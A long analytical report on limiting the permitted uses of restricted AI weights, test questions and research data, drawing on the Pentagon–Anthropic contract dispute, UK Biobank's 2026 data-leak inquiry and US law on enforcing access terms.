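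"Lawful" is also a weaker outside limit than it sounds, at least for weapons, because where Congress has not legislated, the military largely sets its own limits. Rosen explains that Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous tests of lethal autonomous systems before deployment, is an internal department policy and not a statute. The department can therefore change it. Its own lawyers would also make the first judgment about whether a use was legal, often in classified programmes that outsiders cannot examine.

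### Unreliable uses and unacceptable ones

Anthropic explained its exclusions by saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also said that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

The claim about reliability is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone's politics. A legal use can still be a bad use of a particular product, and the developer usually knows a good deal about how its model fails. The claim can also be tested, and the department and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. If reliability were the only concern, the contract could permit autonomous weapons once a model had passed an agreed test.

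This reasoning applies less well to surveillance. Much of the danger there comes from a model that works well, because it could easily combine scattered records into profiles of millions of people, although Anthropic also warned that Claude might malfunction and collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mostly about values, and better performance would make it stronger. A company may normally refuse to sell something for a purpose it finds wrong. The refusal is more troubling if only two or three companies can supply the product, because their preferences then work rather like legislation. Hegseth's remark about the number of other suppliers suggests that the department had more options than that.

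Both exclusions are much narrower than the publicity might suggest. Fully autonomous weapons are only a small part of military AI, and Rosen notes that armed forces already use AI to help generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. The ban presumably wouldn't cover a system that proposes targets for a person to approve. Rosen also points out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

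Anthropic's two exclusions would narrow the catch-all clause, but their boundaries are uncertain. For example, it is unclear how many people an agency can track before the surveillance counts as "mass". The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The episode looks smaller in the California record. An unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor, Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Michael's memorandum still cited the episode as one of the things that increased the risk.

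### What OpenAI's exclusions might add

OpenAI made its own agreement with the department as the dispute reached a critical point. According to Rosen, it accepted an "any lawful purposes" clause and negotiated safeguards. These reportedly restrict mass domestic surveillance, prohibit using the models to direct fully autonomous weapons, keep the models in the cloud, and place security-cleared OpenAI engineers inside the Pentagon. The parties had not released the contract when Rosen wrote.

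On that description, OpenAI got nearly the same two exclusions that the department had refused to accept from Anthropic. The department may have accepted OpenAI's because they depend on existing law and Anthropic's did not. Lin's explanation is that the department was punishing Anthropic for arguing in public and cared less about the terms. Without the text, it is impossible to say how much each reason explains.

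Small changes in wording would decide whether such an exclusion adds anything to "lawful". The examples below are invented.

| Wording | What it adds to "all lawful purposes" |
|---|---|
| "No unlawful mass surveillance of Americans" | Nothing |
| "No mass surveillance of Americans contrary to law or policy as of today" | Protection if Congress or the department later relaxes the rules |
| "No mass surveillance of Americans, even where lawful" | A real exclusion, if the contract defines "mass" |
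| "No mass surveillance of Americans, as the department interprets that term" | Very little |

A contract that permits all lawful purposes but separately excludes some uses also needs to specify which term prevails. Otherwise the department could argue that any lawful use is permitted, and OpenAI could argue that the exclusion controls because it is more specific.

The reported technical safeguards may limit use more than the exclusions do. A drone that must work without a network connection cannot rely on a model that runs only in the cloud, whatever the contract permits. Engineers on site might notice a prohibited use, although it is unclear what they can see or whether they can report it outside the department. In a memo to staff that the press later obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He runs a competitor that the department had just cut off, so his opinion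 is weak evidence about a contract that outsiders cannot read.

Much less is public about other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised the same concerns, which suggests that they accepted the standard clause, but the court's account of the meeting includes no names or terms. Under his January order, any company selling AI services to the department will now start from "any lawful use" and have to negotiate exceptions.

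### Bargaining power

The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, yet Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The feared loss was so much larger because the government, unlike an ordinary customer who dislikes a clause, can tell thousands of other companies to take their business elsewhere too. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

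Hegseth's announcement barred contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the Justice Department later said in court that they could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then contractors had begun to reconsider their reliance on Claude, so the threat had some effect even though its legal basis was weak.

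The government needed Anthropic too. It gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and in April officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. That dependence may help explain why Anthropic could refuse for so long. A small non-profit that supplies a test set would find it much harder to refuse a powerful recipient.

Providers of restricted weights and test sets usually have the stronger bargaining position because they hold a file the applicant wants. The Pentagon dispute shows that a large enough recipient can reverse this and demand a catch-all clause. OpenAI had similar leverage over Epoch AI because it paid for and owned most of the FrontierMath problems. In such cases, better drafting does little to help the provider unless it can manage without the recipient.

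### Evidence of misuse

None of this shows that the department misused Claude, and its refusal to promise not to use the model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons is poor evidence that it planned to. The department has said it does not intend either use, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the exclusions would have restricted it little in practice, and it objected mainly to a supplier setting any limits. It may also have wanted to be able to use the model in those ways later.

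Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, so the lack of reported breaches is not good evidence of compliance either, and it's also unclear from this case whether the two exclusions prevented anything during the years when the department accepted them. Claude Gov's risk scores might help answer that question, but Anthropic cannot read them.

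## What does UK Biobank show about purposes and compliance?

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers, has given researchers access for limited purposes since 2012. No provider of restricted AI weights or test questions seems to have a comparable record. Tens of thousands of researchers have used the data in several thousand projects. Some contracts have expired, some institutions have failed to account for their copies of the data, and newspapers have challenged particular uses.

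The charity also published an inquiry in June 2026, after sellers in China had offered its data online. UK Biobank (2026) apologises there for having "not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers use the data. The inquiry is frank, but it was not independent. Three of the committee's five members were trustees, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, whom the committee also interviewed as a member of the executive team. Much of the account of the sales comes from the hospitals involved, and UK Biobank has had little chance to verify it.

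### A narrow project under a broad purpose

UK Biobank accepts applications from researchers in universities, charities, governments and companies around the world for "health-related research that is in the public interest". Participants agreed to that purpose, and to use by both industry and academics, when they joined between 2006 and 2010.

To get data from UK Biobank, an institution first has to show a track record of legitimate health research. It then submits a summary of the planned project, specifies the category of data it needs, and confirms that the work is health-related and in the public interest. If UK Biobank approves the project, the institution signs a standard Material Transfer Agreement, which normally lasts three years and is not negotiable. The agreement limits the institution to its approved research and forbids it to sell or pass the data to anyone unauthorised.

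The broad purpose therefore mainly determines which projects UK Biobank may approve, and the project description defines what the recipient may do. UK Biobank publishes a summary of every project, so outsiders can see roughly what it has allowed.

Project descriptions have also become broader. At first, researchers received specific datasets to answer a question they had specified in advance. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, UK Biobank began to allow exploratory projects with less specific datasets. Geneticists had a good reason to want this, because they often search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease without first suspecting a particular one. But a project described as "explore the genetics of heart disease" excludes far fewer analyses than one described as testing whether a single variant raises blood pressure.

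### Insurers and race research

In November 2023, The Observer reported that UK Biobank had given insurance-sector companies access to data, including for tools that predict disease risk. In its early years, the charity had assured the public that insurers would not receive even anonymised data. UK Biobank replied that this assurance no longer applied because participants' original information and consent forms allowed private companies to do health-related research.

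Both sides had a point. Predicting disease is plainly health-related, and better predictions could help people get treatment earlier. But an insurer could also use those predictions to charge people more or refuse them coverage, which many volunteers would not consider in the public interest. The broad purpose can't settle that disagreement. UK Biobank could have avoided most of it by stating whether recipients may use the data to develop tools for pricing insurance or deciding whom to cover.

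According to UK Biobank, 31 participants withdrew after the reports about insurers, compared with 166 after separate reporting about researchers in China. The 31 withdrawals are weak evidence that participants accept insurers' use of their data, since people who missed the coverage had no reason to react.

In October 2024, The Guardian reported on undercover recordings in which members of a group promoting "race science" discussed having UK Biobank data. If they had it without approval, the wording of the permitted purpose made no difference. The breadth of that purpose would matter if an approved researcher proposed to compare, say, the cognitive test scores of ethnic groups. The researcher could present that as a study of brain health, and the reviewers would have to decide whether it served the public interest.

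UK Biobank replied to The Guardian that month in *A message to our participants* (2024). It told volunteers that it vetted every applicant in depth and checked each annual report against the original application, and that researchers would "no longer download de-identified data". That was true of most new access, but about 3,000 projects had still held downloaded copies a few months earlier. Before the listings came to light, the campaign group medConfidential had already complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026) that "safeguards promised in theory are undermined in practice".

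### Straying from the approved project

The inquiry describes three kinds of out-of-scope use. In the first, a researcher uses the data for a different purpose that would still count as health-related research in the public interest. In the second, the researcher uses it for something that isn't health-related research at all. In the third, the researcher adds a subsidiary purpose that counts as legitimate health research in their own country but that UK Biobank's agreement does not allow.

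A study of diabetes by a team with approval to study asthma would be an example of the first kind. It breaks the agreement only because the agreement limits use to the approved project. If UK Biobank had relied on the broad purpose alone, the team could have changed subject without asking. Whether that would matter is debatable, since UK Biobank might well have approved the diabetes study. But the narrower limit gives UK Biobank a chance to consider the new study's risks and keeps the public list of projects accurate.

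UK Biobank says "there are instances" of out-of-scope use but gives no numbers or examples. Its main check is a compulsory annual report, in which each institution confirms that the right people have access and that it is complying with the agreement. Staff also compare publications and patents with the approved project, check that the authors include registered researchers, and ask the institution to explain any mismatch.

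These checks should detect when a project approved for asthma research publishes a paper on diabetes, but they would probably miss an analysis that a company used internally and never published. The inquiry calls the institutions' declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight. That overstates what they do, because the declaration is an annual form that recipients fill in themselves.

### An anonymous tip and three listings

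On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either summary statistics that anyone could download or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

The records did not include names, addresses or National Health Service (NHS) numbers. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported that the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament they could include age, sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, habits and measurements from biological samples.

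The listing in the original tip advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff approached the seller as a potential buyer, received screenshots of the data and matched them to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's credentials to export data and had offered the data for sale. Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account in much the same way.

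The screenshot in the third listing showed identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when that hospital contacted the seller and examined the dataset on offer, the data matched a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank has no clear explanation for the screenshot. The inquiry's summary still attributes all three listings to people who exported data from UK Biobank's platform, although the detailed account of the third listing is less certain.

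UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya Hospital, Tongji Hospital, Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and Beijing Chao-Yang's partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital. It may reconsider the bans on Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union when its investigation ends. The UK's data protection regulator has also begun a criminal inquiry into whether a third party committed an offence.

UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote in his first message to participants that "we were advised that no sales had been made". The inquiry also believes that nobody bought data from these listings. However, a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained participant-level data linked to the Tongji listing, so at least some of the data had become available outside the hospital. Alibaba removed the listings, but their removal could not show who already had a copy.

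None of UK Biobank's controls for detecting exposed data flagged the listings. The independent expert who advised the committee concluded that the charity might never have known about them without the tip. It is therefore impossible to estimate how often such sales happen. The three known listings, few for a resource with more than 28,000 researchers on its mailing list, are only those that someone reported or that staff found once they knew where to look.

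### How participants' records left the platform

Until 2020, UK Biobank sent approved researchers copies of the data to analyse on their own computers. It then built a trusted research environment, the Research Analysis Platform, mainly because the participants' full genome sequences were too large to send to everyone. Researchers could never download those sequences, but they could still download most other data. UK Biobank began requiring nearly all researchers to work on the platform only in mid-2024.

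From then on, the platform blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied. Researchers could still download files they had created, because they needed to take away the results that journals require. A researcher could change a file of participants' records, label it as results and download it. In its rules and training, UK Biobank told researchers not to do this, but the platform didn't prevent it. The company that ran the platform monitored unusual downloads only after they had happened.

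An output check would have closed this gap. UK Biobank was already planning an automated one, and its estimate that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff helps explain the delay. But in 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England that researchers would not get family doctors' records through the platform until output checks were in place. UK Biobank therefore accepted that the platform was not secure enough for new data, but left existing data exposed to the same risk.

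The first remedy Collins announced, in April, was a strict limit on the size of exported files, with daily monitoring. A size limit does not reliably separate results from participants' records, because ten short numbers for each of 500,000 people fit into a file of about 25 megabytes, and legitimate results from genetic studies are often larger. The inquiry was right to insist on inspection of the files' contents.

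### The copies already downloaded

An output check does nothing about data that left before it existed. Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. The inquiry gives three estimates of the institutions involved:

- About 1,500 had permission to download data before the platform became the default.
- About 700 had agreements that had expired and had not confirmed that they had deleted the data.
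- About 200 had valid exemptions from the 2024 restriction on downloads, typically until the end of 2026.

UK Biobank does not say how much these groups overlap, so dividing 700 by 1,500 would not give a reliable failure rate. Some of the 700 may have deleted everything but ignored the reminders, and UK Biobank cannot distinguish them from institutions that still have the files. The duty to delete continues after an agreement expires.

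Data also leaks from downloaded copies when researchers are doing exactly what UK Biobank approved. Journals commonly ask scientists to publish their analysis code, and some researchers have accidentally uploaded participants' records with it to GitHub, a public code-sharing site where anyone could copy them. Narrowing the approved purpose would not have prevented this, because the researchers were already keeping to it. The inquiry's solution is to leave as few copies as possible on researchers' own computers.

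The committee recommended removing downloaded data "as far as possible" and auditing a sample of institutions chosen by risk. UK Biobank's agreement already gave it the right to audit, although the inquiry mentions no audits under it before 2026. UK Biobank has since hired the accountancy firm KPMG and the standards body BSI to collect evidence of deletion from about 1,000 institutions, according to its *Data deletion Inspections* (2026). It had stopped most downloads two years earlier, but awarded the contracts without competition because of "extreme and unavoidable urgency".

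### Closing and reopening the platform

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April 2026, at the government's request. The closure stopped analyses that were running, and researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines and of funding milestones put at risk. UK Biobank initially expected to reopen the platform in early May.

The board accepted all nine of the inquiry's recommendations. Besides deletion audits and output checks, they included a complete review of how UK Biobank approves and monitors researchers, consideration of tougher sanctions, and a dedicated security team to look for exposed data. The committee also wanted staff to alert the board to such incidents within 24 hours. In April, the full board learned of the listings a week after the tip.

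UK Biobank then planned to restore access in phases from September. Its chief executive told researchers that they would not be able to download results at first (Collins 2026, *UKB-RAP*). A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. Only researchers and institutions that had completed their training, annual reports and required deletions would regain access. UK Biobank would extend every project by six months.

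UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds two conditions for reopening that are outside researchers' control. External experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to give their approval. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed the platform's security, but the approvals were still outstanding, as Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening". As of early December, it was unclear whether any researchers had regained access.

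Requiring institutions to prove compliance before they return to UK Biobank gives them a much stronger reason to answer than another reminder would. This works because UK Biobank controls something they still want, but an institution that has finished its research and kept its files has little to lose by staying away.

### What better wording could have prevented

The listings aren't evidence against broad purposes. Selling participants' records breaks UK Biobank's agreement, and would also break one that permitted any kind of research but banned resale. The people who reportedly exported the data weren't registered on the projects, and no definition of "health-related" would have stopped them from using a colleague's password. The insurance projects are better evidence about breadth, because people objected to uses that UK Biobank had allowed.

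| What happens | Does the broad purpose allow it? | Does the approved project allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A team approved to study asthma studies diabetes instead | Probably | No |
| A researcher uses the data for something unrelated to health | No | No |
| A company develops a disease-prediction tool for insurers, as approved | Disputed | Yes |
| An unregistered colleague exports the data and offers them for sale | No | No |
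| A researcher accidentally publishes records with the code for an approved study | The purpose is allowed, but the disclosure is not | The purpose is allowed, but the disclosure is not |

More precise wording would help most with the insurance projects. UK Biobank already has a suitable limit for cases like the asthma team's, but it needs to detect when someone crosses it. To address the sales and accidental disclosures, it needs better control of accounts and files.

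UK Biobank's record can't show whether narrow project descriptions make researchers more likely to comply. UK Biobank has used them throughout, so no group has worked under the broad purpose alone for comparison, and it has not published a count of out-of-scope uses.

### Applying this to AI weights and test questions

Like UK Biobank, a provider of AI material could state a broad purpose, such as "research on AI safety", and limit each recipient to the experiment described in its application. Publishing project summaries would also help, although a summary of a hazardous biology project might have to omit the most important details.

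Someone who has not accepted Google's terms for AlphaFold 3 could also borrow a colleague's credentials on a university's shared computing cluster. Vetting the named applicant gives little protection if the institution doesn't control who logs in. UK Biobank could at least trace the data to particular projects by matching the records and identifiers to what it had supplied. The identifier in each AlphaFold 3 download could allow similar tracing if a leaked copy still contained it.

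A size limit on exports from a provider's platform would protect model weights better than test questions. AlphaFold 3's parameters are much larger than its predictions, so the limit could allow predictions through while making the weights harder to remove, unless the user split them into many pieces. Hundreds of mathematics problems fit into a very small text file. A user could also photograph the screen or remember a question, which no output check would catch.

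UK Biobank's review of publications is less useful for AI. Its researchers must publish their findings, so staff can compare their papers with the approved project. An AI company that uses a secret test to choose between versions of a model doesn't have to publish anything about it. But a test set with thirty recipients doesn't need 80 people to check files, and its provider could review each request individually.

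UK Biobank and providers of AI material also have different reasons for limiting purposes. UK Biobank made promises to half a million volunteers, who can withdraw if they think it has broken those promises. A set of mathematics problems has no such participants, although its authors may care who uses their work. A provider of AI material can therefore weigh mainly misuse, contamination and the value of the research when deciding how broad a purpose to allow.

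Models trained on participants' data are a problem for both fields. The inquiry reports a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce records from its training data, and it calls for a faster review of that risk. NIH already restricts generative models trained on its genomic data. UK Biobank's planned output check might not be enough, because trained weights are long lists of numbers. A reviewer who searched the file for participants' records could find none and approve it. The reviewer would have to test what the model reproduces, or keep the weights on the platform and check the answers that researchers take away.

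## Can a provider enforce these terms in court?

A provider that discovers a breach can sue, but almost none have. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found no AI developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use, despite many open violations. In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described responsible-use clauses as untested in court. The relevant rulings since then mostly come from related disputes, such as those over website scraping, so any answer about restricted weights or test questions is partly a prediction.

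Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expect providers to struggle in most suits to enforce such terms. They argue that developers probably own no copyright in weights or outputs, and that federal copyright law may override contract terms meant to replace that protection. Many users also never agreed to the terms, and competition law could invalidate any term that keeps out rivals. Henderson and Lemley mainly discuss terms that companies offer to the public, and a signed access agreement with a named recipient could be easier to enforce.

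A provider has four main routes under US law:

| Route | What the provider must prove | Whom it can sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | It owns a protected work, which the defendant copied, adapted or distributed without permission | Anyone, including strangers | An end to the infringement; damages or the infringer's profits; sometimes destruction of copies |
| Contract | The defendant agreed to the terms and broke them, causing a loss | Only those who agreed | Compensation; sometimes an order to comply |
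| Trade secrets | The material is secret, valuable because it is secret, and reasonably protected; the defendant obtained, disclosed or used it improperly | Recipients who break a duty of secrecy, and outsiders who knew or should have known about the breach | An order to stop; damages |
| Computer-access law | The defendant entered a computer, or a closed part of it, without authorisation and caused enough loss | Intruders | Compensation; an order to stop; criminal penalties if prosecutors bring a case |

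### Copyright in weights and test questions

Copyright would be the most useful route because a provider could enforce it against people who never agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley doubt that it covers weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have formed the expressive parts of a work, and compares someone who prompts an AI to a client instructing a commissioned artist. Developers have similarly indirect control over their weights, because they choose only the data and the training method. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't protect a method of operation.

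Like model weights, object code (the ones and zeros of a finished program) is hard for people to read, yet copyright protects it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote the weights. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but a user can usually run the weights with different software.

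Most later commentary also considers copyright in model weights unlikely, including Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but finds no settled precedent. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* reports similar objections to copyright under EU law and considers the EU's separate right in databases. That right rewards investment in collecting data, not in creating them, so it is hard to apply to weights, which are created by training.

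Test questions have a stronger claim to copyright, because people usually write them. Copyright covers the wording of a mathematics problem but not the idea behind it, so it offers less protection against a close imitation. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against a legal research startup that had used human-written content from Westlaw, a legal database. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

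Copyright in the questions might give their owner a claim over a model trained on them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a work in the legal sense, anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy. European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether models contain such copies. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that the models could reproduce, while the English High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. In the US, the defendant could also argue fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

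### Conditions and promises

If the provider owns copyright, the claims it can bring depend largely on whether a limit in the licence is a condition or a promise. If a recipient may copy test questions only on condition that it doesn't republish them, posting them online infringes copyright because the recipient no longer has permission. If the provider instead gives permission outright and the recipient separately promises not to republish, breaking that promise is in itself only a breach of contract. The difference affects damages, because a copyright owner who registered the work in time can claim an amount within a range set by statute without proving its loss.

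Labelling a term a condition doesn't always make breaking it copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), players of the online game World of Warcraft had used a program that played for them, which the game's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that they had not infringed copyright, because the ban had too little to do with copying, adapting or distributing the game. By the same reasoning, a ban on sharing test questions is closely related to copyright's rights, but a ban on using a lawful copy to choose between model versions is much less so.

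The distinction matters little for weights if nobody owns copyright in them. The agreement can still allow the provider to end access if the user breaches it.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the US, contract law is mostly state law, and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "pre-empts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. Pre-emption can apply to material of the general kind that copyright covers even when copyright doesn't protect that material, so a provider with no copyright in its weights or data could still lose a contract claim because the claim is equivalent to copyright. Courts usually ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement.

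US appeals courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a database of telephone listings under a licence that prohibited commercial use, then sold access to the data online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence without finding that the listings were copyrighted, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. The licence was similar to a permitted-use clause for model weights. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions.

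Judge William Alsup went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a case about a company that scraped and sold public posts from the social network X. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) explains that he looked beyond section 301 to a second kind of pre-emption, which applies when a state-law claim conflicts with the purposes of copyright law. He held that X's claims conflicted with those purposes because X didn't own its users' posts, and its terms would have overridden fair use and restricted material that Congress had left free. The law professor Guy Rub welcomed the approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, partly because it avoids a line of Ninth Circuit rulings that had rejected the section 301 defence in contract cases.

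Alsup objected to standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He expressly excluded from that objection "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", which describes many access agreements.

The most relevant decision of 2026 favours enforcement. Reddit sued Anthropic in California for scraping its forums to train Claude, and Anthropic argued that this was a copyright case for the federal courts. In March, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent all five claims, including breach of contract, back to the state court. She found that they concerned matters other than copying, including limits on the "method and purpose of access". Permitted-use clauses also limit the purpose of access. However, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, the order decides only where the case is heard. It rests on allegations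 that Anthropic has not yet had to answer, and the judge had to resolve any doubt about jurisdiction in Reddit's favour. The state court may also still have to consider the conflict that worried Alsup.

*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) takes a firmer position than Henderson and Lemley. It concludes that a developer who trains a commercial model on research-only data faces contract liability and an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), whether or not the data are copyrighted. This is a fair reading of *ProCD*, but the conclusion assumes that the developer agreed to the terms and that the court follows *ProCD*.

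### Terms that keep out rivals

Henderson and Lemley consider bans on building competing models the weakest use restrictions, because such bans resemble copyright in the outputs and also restrict competition. Antitrust courts are more suspicious of a company that deals only with people who agree not to compete than of one that refuses to deal at all, and California voids most non-compete agreements. The terms for AlphaFold 3 and FLUX both prohibit training certain rival models, so those clauses are probably harder to enforce than the rest of the terms.

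Non-commercial limits should be enforceable wherever courts follow *ProCD*. Specific safety restrictions that have little to do with copying, such as a ban on impersonating real people, have a reasonable chance of being enforced. It is less clear whether courts would enforce a ban on training with secret test questions, because it restricts a form of copying but also protects the test's accuracy and leaves the recipient free to compete.

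AI companies also have a reason not to litigate these questions. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of violating its terms by copying Claude's abilities through distillation. At the time, Anthropic was trying to have Reddit's contract claims against it treated as copyright claims. A court victory over the laboratories could have strengthened the kind of terms that websites use against Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect such copying. A non-profit that writes its own test questions doesn't have this conflict, but it has far less money for lawyers.

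### Secrets and break-ins

Trade-secret law doesn't require a human author. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the growing number of AI trade-secret suits partly to the lack of other intellectual property protection for AI. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a trade secret must not be generally known, must have economic value because it is not generally known, and must be subject to reasonable precautions. Restricted weights can qualify if the provider binds every recipient to secrecy. Unpublished evaluation questions can too, although a non-profit may find it harder to show that their secrecy has economic value. Google's terms for AlphaGenome allow recipients to pass the weights to other non-commercial organisations, which would make it harder for Google to argue that the weights are secret.

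Proving what the defendant did can be harder than proving that the secret existed. A federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI because xAI's revised complaint did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). A test provider whose only evidence is a suspiciously high score would face the same problem. The law also permits reverse engineering, so someone who studies a hosted model's answers has not necessarily stolen a secret. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft if nobody has copyright in the answers.

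Computer-access law is of little use against recipients who misuse a file they were allowed to download. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a police database, against his department's rules. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database. A scientist who receives the AlphaFold 3 parameters legitimately and then uses them for a drug company is in a similar position.

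The Act is more useful for hosted access, where an intruder has to get into the provider's system. In December 2024, for example, Microsoft sued people it accused of using stolen customer credentials to generate prohibited images with its hosted AI models.

The Ninth Circuit complicated this in August 2026, when it lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI browser off Amazon's website. The court held that when a customer tells an AI agent to act on the site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). If an approved researcher lets an outside company's agent work through their account, the provider may therefore have a claim only against the researcher. However, the ruling concerned a preliminary order and depended on the facts of the case, and Ropes & Gray's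 *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the issue a question of first impression.

### Proving a loss

Contract damages compensate the provider for what it lost, which may be nothing. Google gives away the AlphaFold 3 parameters and offers no commercial version on the request form, so a court would have no obvious price for a forbidden commercial use. Black Forest Labs has an easier case because it sells commercial licences for FLUX. When someone uses a model to hurt other people, the victims bear most of the loss, but they have no contract with the recipient. Public authorities can sometimes act instead. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The models' developers had not sued, even though their licences generally prohibited such images.

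The parties can agree in advance on the damages for a breach. US courts generally enforce such a clause if the amount is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. Suppose replacing each of 300 leaked test questions would cost $1,000. A clause setting damages at $300,000 for a leak of the whole set would be easy to defend, but one setting them at $50 million would not. The estimate is much harder to make for dangerous weights, since the loss from a leak could be zero or enormous.

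An injunction is often more useful to the provider than damages, because it can order a recipient to stop using the material and delete it. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) sets out the test for a permanent injunction in US federal courts. The claimant must show that it has suffered irreparable injury and that money would be inadequate, and the court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. The difficulty of calculating damages suggests that money would be inadequate, which helps the provider. In many agreements, the recipient also accepts in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm. This is useful evidence but doesn't bind the judge.

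A court can also tailor the order. In trade-secret cases, a "head-start" injunction bars the defendant from using what it took for as long as it would have needed to develop the same thing lawfully. That remedy might fit a case where a company built a model from restricted weights. If a model's test score is contaminated, an order to withdraw the score would do more good than an order to withdraw the model.

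### Three recipients

A university that has negotiated and signed an access agreement is by far the easiest recipient to hold to its terms. It can't plausibly deny that it agreed, and Alsup did not disturb contracts of this kind. The agreement can impose a duty of secrecy, which also supports a trade-secret claim. It can specify which court hears disputes, set the amount of damages, and make the university responsible for its staff and students. The university has assets, and it can find out who used the file. The provider must still prove a breach, which is very hard if it relies on a catch-all clause.

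US state universities are often immune from damages claims in federal courts, including claims for copyright infringement. A provider should specify in the agreement where it can sue, and check that the person signing for the university has the power to waive any immunity.

Someone who clicked "accept" on a web page has probably made a contract. Courts generally enforce terms that a user must actively accept and refuse to enforce terms that are only linked somewhere on the site. Pages that treat signing in as agreement are an intermediate case. But a doctoral student who clicks usually has no authority to commit the university, so the provider may only have a promise from the student, who doesn't control the computing cluster and has little money. Standard terms are also open to the pre-emption and competition arguments. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026)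 see limited potential in better consent procedures and propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

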